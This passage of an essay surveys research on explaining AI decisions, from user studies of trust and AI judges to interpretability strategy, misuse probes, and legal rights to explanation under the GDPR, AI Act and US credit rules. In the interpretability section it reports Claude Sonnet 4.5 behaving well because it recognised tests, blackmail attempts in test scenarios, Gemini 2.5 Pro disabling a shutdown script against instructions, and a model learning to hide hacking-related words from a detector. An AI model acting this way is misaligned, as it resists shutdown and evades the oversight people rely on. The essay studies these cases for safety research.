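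Ratings can also fail to reflect differences in what people learn. Zukerman describes a 2024 experiment by Maruf and colleagues on explanations of a model that evaluates cars. One kind of explanation included how widely it applied, for example that the model accepted 70 of 80 cars with four doors and a large boot. Another kind addressed whatever might surprise the reader, such as a feature that seemed important but had no effect. People liked the two about equally. The first kind gives readers a number they can use to predict the model's decisions, but the ratings don't measure whether anyone predicted better.

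People may also dislike an explanation that describes the model correctly. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a simple classifier on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. An explanation that cites "Chicago" is causally correct, because the classifier works from the words in a review, but earlier studies suggest that such odd-looking cues can make people trust a system less.

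Qu and colleagues asked language models why words like "Chicago" might give away a fake review. One suggested pattern was that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. When four language models were given all the suggested patterns, their accuracy at spotting fakes rose by two to five percentage points. The patterns also helped a classifier trained on Chicago hotels to judge reviews from other cities. This is reasonable evidence that the patterns, taken together, describe fake reviews. In a separate evaluation, they helped people understand the cues. However, the original classifier still responds to the word "Chicago" regardless of why people write it, so the researchers treat the suggestions as hypotheses, not as faithful explanations of a model.

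### More reliance without more accuracy

Tešić and Hahn point out that giving people an explanation for an event has consistently made them more confident in it. Marusich and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with AI predictions. Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. For each case, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation of the prediction, while the others saw one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

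The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The result for mild persuasion was similar but not statistically significant. Extreme persuasion worked less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The explanations also had no clear effect on calibration, or how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy.

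People can follow a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the model is right about 14 cases out of 20. Someone who follows 12 of its right predictions and three of its six wrong ones gets 15 cases right. If an explanation persuades her to follow one more of each, she follows the model 17 times instead of 15 but still gets 15 cases right. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment, since reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

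### Flaws that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was originally sound, but in most cases the researchers had added one kind of flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

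| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Contains invented details | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues found that trust in a model correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement. They conclude that people often trust a model because they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. But contradictions and invented details lowered both trust and agreement, so flaws did matter, mainly when participants noticed them. Participants who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one gave 1.99.

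Participants found omissions the hardest flaw to spot, although some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. The worst omissions for a safety researcher are probably even harder to spot, because a reader can sometimes notice that an argument skips a step but can't tell from the text that a model followed a hint it never mentioned.

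People also reported errors more often when the reasoning was worded hesitantly (50.4% of cases) than when it was worded confidently (40.5%). Agreement and trust hardly changed, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this effect.

### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking study that also appears in Sun's thesis, had a more encouraging result. Each of 208 people saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

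| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Helpfulness rating (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Share who opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found the explanations helpful, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they followed the model, whether it was right or wrong. Fewer people read all the documents to check the model when they had an explanation, though only three of the 208 never opened one. In an earlier study where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people followed a link only 22% to 28% of the time.

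These findings probably differ mainly because participants had different access to evidence. Warren and colleagues' participants could compare an explanation with the documents, and some said that mismatches helped them spot the model's mistakes. Marusich and colleagues' participants couldn't check explanations this way. A table of a student's study time and absences doesn't show whether she passed, so it is hard to fault an explanation that says she will pass because of her study habits. The results on flawed reasoning are consistent with this, since readers can check a contradiction against the text and an invented detail against the picture, but have nothing to check a missing step against.

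The studies also gave people different choices. Someone with doubts can easily choose "do more research" when it is offered, but Marusich and colleagues made people choose between two answers. Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, which probably made people look harder than they normally would.

The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. In the fact-checking study, people who saw an explanation of the verdict relied on wrong predictions four percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase in over-reliance. All three groups could open the documents, so the study didn't test whether having the documents prevented over-reliance.

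Evidence can mislead people too. When Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, which often come with an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as judges on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture, the question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting that answer.

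| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept answers, both right and wrong, but didn't clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. The extra wrong answers they accepted were nearly balanced by extra right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and didn't show most of the change. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary justifications.

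The researchers also tried two control texts: generic filler about "key visual elements" and an explanation borrowed from a different question. The filler made the judges slightly stricter on average, and the borrowed explanations made all 14 judges stricter. So attaching just any text wasn't enough, and the explanation had to fit the answer. Four people rated how well a sample of the texts read as reasoning for the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The step-by-step and persuasive explanations averaged 4.54 out of 5, and the controls averaged 1.92.

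These ratings confirm that the explanations were coherent, but they don't show that people would have believed the wrong answers, because nobody asked the raters to use the explanations to judge the answers. The result for the AI judges is still a clear reason to be wary of coherence. The same model wrote supporting explanations for both right and wrong answers, so an explanation that fit its answer well was poor evidence that the answer was right.

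Some judges were easier to mislead than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. Persuasive explanations also misled judges on questions they could usually answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, these explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

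Better instructions help judges catch errors, but they can also lead judges to report errors that aren't there. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, made them reject more wrong answers on average, though the effect varied from model to model. Park and colleagues asked AI models to look for missing steps in reasoning. The models caught 31% of the omissions when asked about errors in general and 90% when asked specifically about omissions, but the specific question also led them to report an error in half of the sound explanations.

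## What has been enough in safety work and in law

Neither people nor AI judges can reliably spot a bad explanation by reading it, but safety teams and lenders still have to act on explanations. The explanations they accept, and the problems that follow when they accept weak ones, are practical evidence about the four standards.

### The pragmatic case

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging a method by how well it does on a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as rewording a prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and try something more elaborate only if those fail. By this standard,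 a partial understanding is enough if it solves the problem.

In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers then subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

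Nobody had a full account of how Sonnet recognised a test, but the researchers went beyond correlation by changing the activations and observing the effect. This mattered because several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The 8% figure still needs some caution because, according to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty in such work is checking that the behaviour depended on the model's awareness of a test and wasn't a side effect of the intervention.

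The team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, was less successful. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few dictionary items, but it learned little from those scores about what the autoencoders were good for. It learned more from testing its prediction that a probe using a few readable dictionary items would hold up better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe. The prediction mostly failed, so in this case the simpler description of the activations was not more reliable.

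The team cut back its work on autoencoders but still values them for finding things nobody was looking for. One study found features that were active when a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or the reverse.

Another investigation needed no access to the model's internals. While solving maths problems at a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority, it always complied.

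This is a causal test of an explanation that first came from reading the model's own text. It shows that the missing priority affected the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the model was merely confused, because a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also obey a firmer instruction.

In these examples, pragmatism gives up completeness more than causal correctness. The researchers accepted very partial explanations, but they checked them with interventions.

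### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, made the opposing case the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that knowing why a safety method works gives people a better idea of which changes will break it. If they have only seen it work, they can't tell when it will stop, like someone who fixes a program by switching settings until the error goes away. This matters because future models will probably differ a great deal from the ones researchers can test now.

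Gao also thinks the field is making measurable progress. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for supplying the right name has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Its test is also somewhat stricter, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over the model's whole training data instead of over similar sentences.

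The comparison is loose, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits rather than finding them in an existing one. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations that researchers have devised. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

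One reader replies to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it undermines the answer, and backup components make that hard in practice. The reader also asks how Gao's goal differs from pragmatism if it is only to have better arguments than before. The two approaches may differ mainly in how long they would wait for practical results. Google DeepMind wants evidence that complex methods help on practical tasks, while Gao would let a method develop for years on small models first.

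The pragmatic approach drew a different criticism in 2026, that progress on a metric can replace understanding without anyone noticing. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than rewording a prompt, but under the pragmatic approach researchers compare the two on the same task. Research then survives if it beats the easier method, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Natural language autoencoders, for example, can help an investigation, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim in the description, and the claim may be made up.

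The criticism is fair about incentives, but a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it, a task that is hard to do well by accident.

### When success on a test carries over

Joshi and colleagues object to pragmatism because success on a proxy task is evidence about another situation only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail in that situation. Google DeepMind gives an example of this danger: a lie detector that reacts only to admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The detector needs a test that includes strategic lies without such admissions.

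Joshi and colleagues see the same problem in the probes that failed on new data. They think the failure was predictable because the training data did not determine which features should carry over. This seems right, although it is easier to say afterwards. Google DeepMind also tells researchers to test on different data and to keep looking for ways a proxy could mislead. The remaining disagreement is whether researchers should state in advance why a result will carry over or find out by trying.

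How good an explanation has to be can depend on what it is used for. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting outputs into two classes needs the weakest guarantee about what the measured quantities represent, steering the model needs a stronger one, and editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the strongest.

Suppose a model stores honesty as *h* and formality as *t*, but a researcher has found only the mixtures *u* = *h* + *t* and *v* = *h* − *t*. A probe can still read honesty perfectly from these mixtures, because *h* = (*u* + *v*)/2. But if the researcher mistakes *u* for honesty and tries to make the model more honest by raising *u* by 2 while holding *v* constant, *h* and *t* each rise by 1, so the model also becomes more formal.

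### When a correlation is enough

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a correlational explanation will do. Suppose a company uses a probe to flag messages for closer inspection. If *c* is the cost of each combination of flag and harm, such as a missed attack or a wasted check, the expected cost per message is the sum of

P(flag, harm) × *c*(flag, harm)

over the four combinations. Only the joint probabilities appear in the formula. Why the flag and the harm go together makes no difference, as long as they go on doing so.

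For example, suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful, and the probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are harmful. Blocking them all would be a poor policy, but a slower and more accurate system can check those 10,890 messages instead of the full million.

Kramár and colleagues found that their redesigned probes for Gemini worked well when paired with a language model as a second classifier. Their work informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Google's use of these probes shows that it found their correlation with misuse worth acting on, but it doesn't show how much misuse they miss.

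The formula stops being a good guide in three situations.

A probe can become less accurate when conditions change, as happened with the deception probes that did much worse on new datasets. If attackers adopt a new style and the probe now catches only half of the harmful messages, it misses 500 instead of 100. The total number of flags falls by less than 4%, so someone who monitors only the number of flags may not notice. Training on more varied data can help, but only with changes that somebody thought to include.

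**The model learns to evade the detector.** In the accidental training run at Google, words about hacking were a useful warning sign until a penalty trained the model to leave them out. One reply to Gao's post argues that this problem limits every method that finds a signal and optimises against it, and that a fuller understanding would help researchers fix the underlying cause instead. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it in a large model.

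**When somebody wants to alter the model**, the formula is not enough, because it uses the probability of harm when a flag is present, and the decision depends on what changing an activation would do. A probe could detect the medical model's failures, but steering did not correct them. Steering did change Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, which the researchers learned only by trying it.

A company can therefore often start with a correlation and ask for causal evidence when it wants to do more than flag cases. A lender can't always do this, because in many places rejected applicants have a legal right to know the reasons.

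### A phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rates people's credit, had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain facts about her, such as socio-demographic data, "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

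The Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert said the company should also provide the scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires.

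In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on people, they have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

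To describe what was "actually applied", an explanation must be causally correct. A factor that only correlated with refusals, like district N in the loan example, would not qualify, however well it predicted them. The Court also requires explanations to be brief so that people can understand the reasons for automated decisions and use their right to contest them, not because short explanations are more likely to be true. The complete list of calculations is therefore not enough, even if it is faithful.

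The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it suits someone in CK's position. If the company had the wrong address for her, she would want to know whether the right one would have got her the contract.

Coherence played a smaller part. The Austrian court took the mismatch between the good score and the refusal as a sign that the company's information was false. A mismatch can expose a bad explanation, but a company that had invented a matching score would have passed the same check.

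CK could not have caught such a company by reading its explanation more carefully. The Court's ruling partly deals with this by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Someone with access to the real procedure can then compare it with the explanation.

The ruling binds other courts in the EU that face the same question. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

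### A new right with little to apply to

The GDPR right is of little use when a bank employee sees a computer's score but really makes the decision to reject an application. The AI Act's *Article 86* is meant to help in such cases. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

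Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. To explain such a system's role, a bank would presumably have to say how its score affected the employee's decision. This is again a causal question, but it concerns the whole decision, not only the model's output. The request for the "main elements" allows the explanation to be simplified.

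It is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027.

For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, another provision applies the AI Act to the companies that sell or use them only if the design changes significantly after that. Read literally, these provisions give applicants no right under Article 86 over a bank's credit model before December 2027, and they might have none afterwards either if the model is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court could read these provisions more generously, but until one does, applicants have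 little to rely on.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Much earlier, in 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require a lender that refuses an application to state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she did not reach the qualifying score is not enough.

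Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for denying credit must be true, whether or not they seem coherent to the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with credit.

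The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason.

Choosing the principal reasons is less straightforward. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 74:

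| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Debt | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 75 | 87 |

Debt is the main reason by the first comparison, because she is 20 points short on debt and only 10 on income. Income is the main reason by the second, because she is 25 points short on it. Both answers are causally correct, since more points on either factor would have raised her total. They differ because they compare her with different people, much as Shapley values change with the baseline. She can't learn from either answer what would be enough for approval. If she raised her income score to the overall average, her total would be 65 and the lender would still refuse her.

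The three sets of rules line up with the four standards roughly as follows:

| | GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal correctness | Required: what the company "actually applied" | Apparently required: the system's role in the decision | Required: factors the lender actually scored |
| Simplicity | Concise, and not just a formula or a list of every step | The main elements | The principal reasons, usually no more than four |
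| Coherence | The person must understand it, but needn't find it sensible | "Clear and meaningful" | Not required |
| Correlation alone | Not enough | Apparently not enough | Not enough |

None of these rules requires an account of a network's internal steps. When a model scores a form with a few dozen entries, a lender can usually find the reasons for a decision by changing the entries and running the model again. This is much harder when a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and letters, because there is no fixed list of scored factors to choose from. The lender could have the model write a fluent refusal notice, but a notice that gave factors the model had not used would break the US rule and fall short of the European one. The lender would still have to change the documents and see whether the decision changed.
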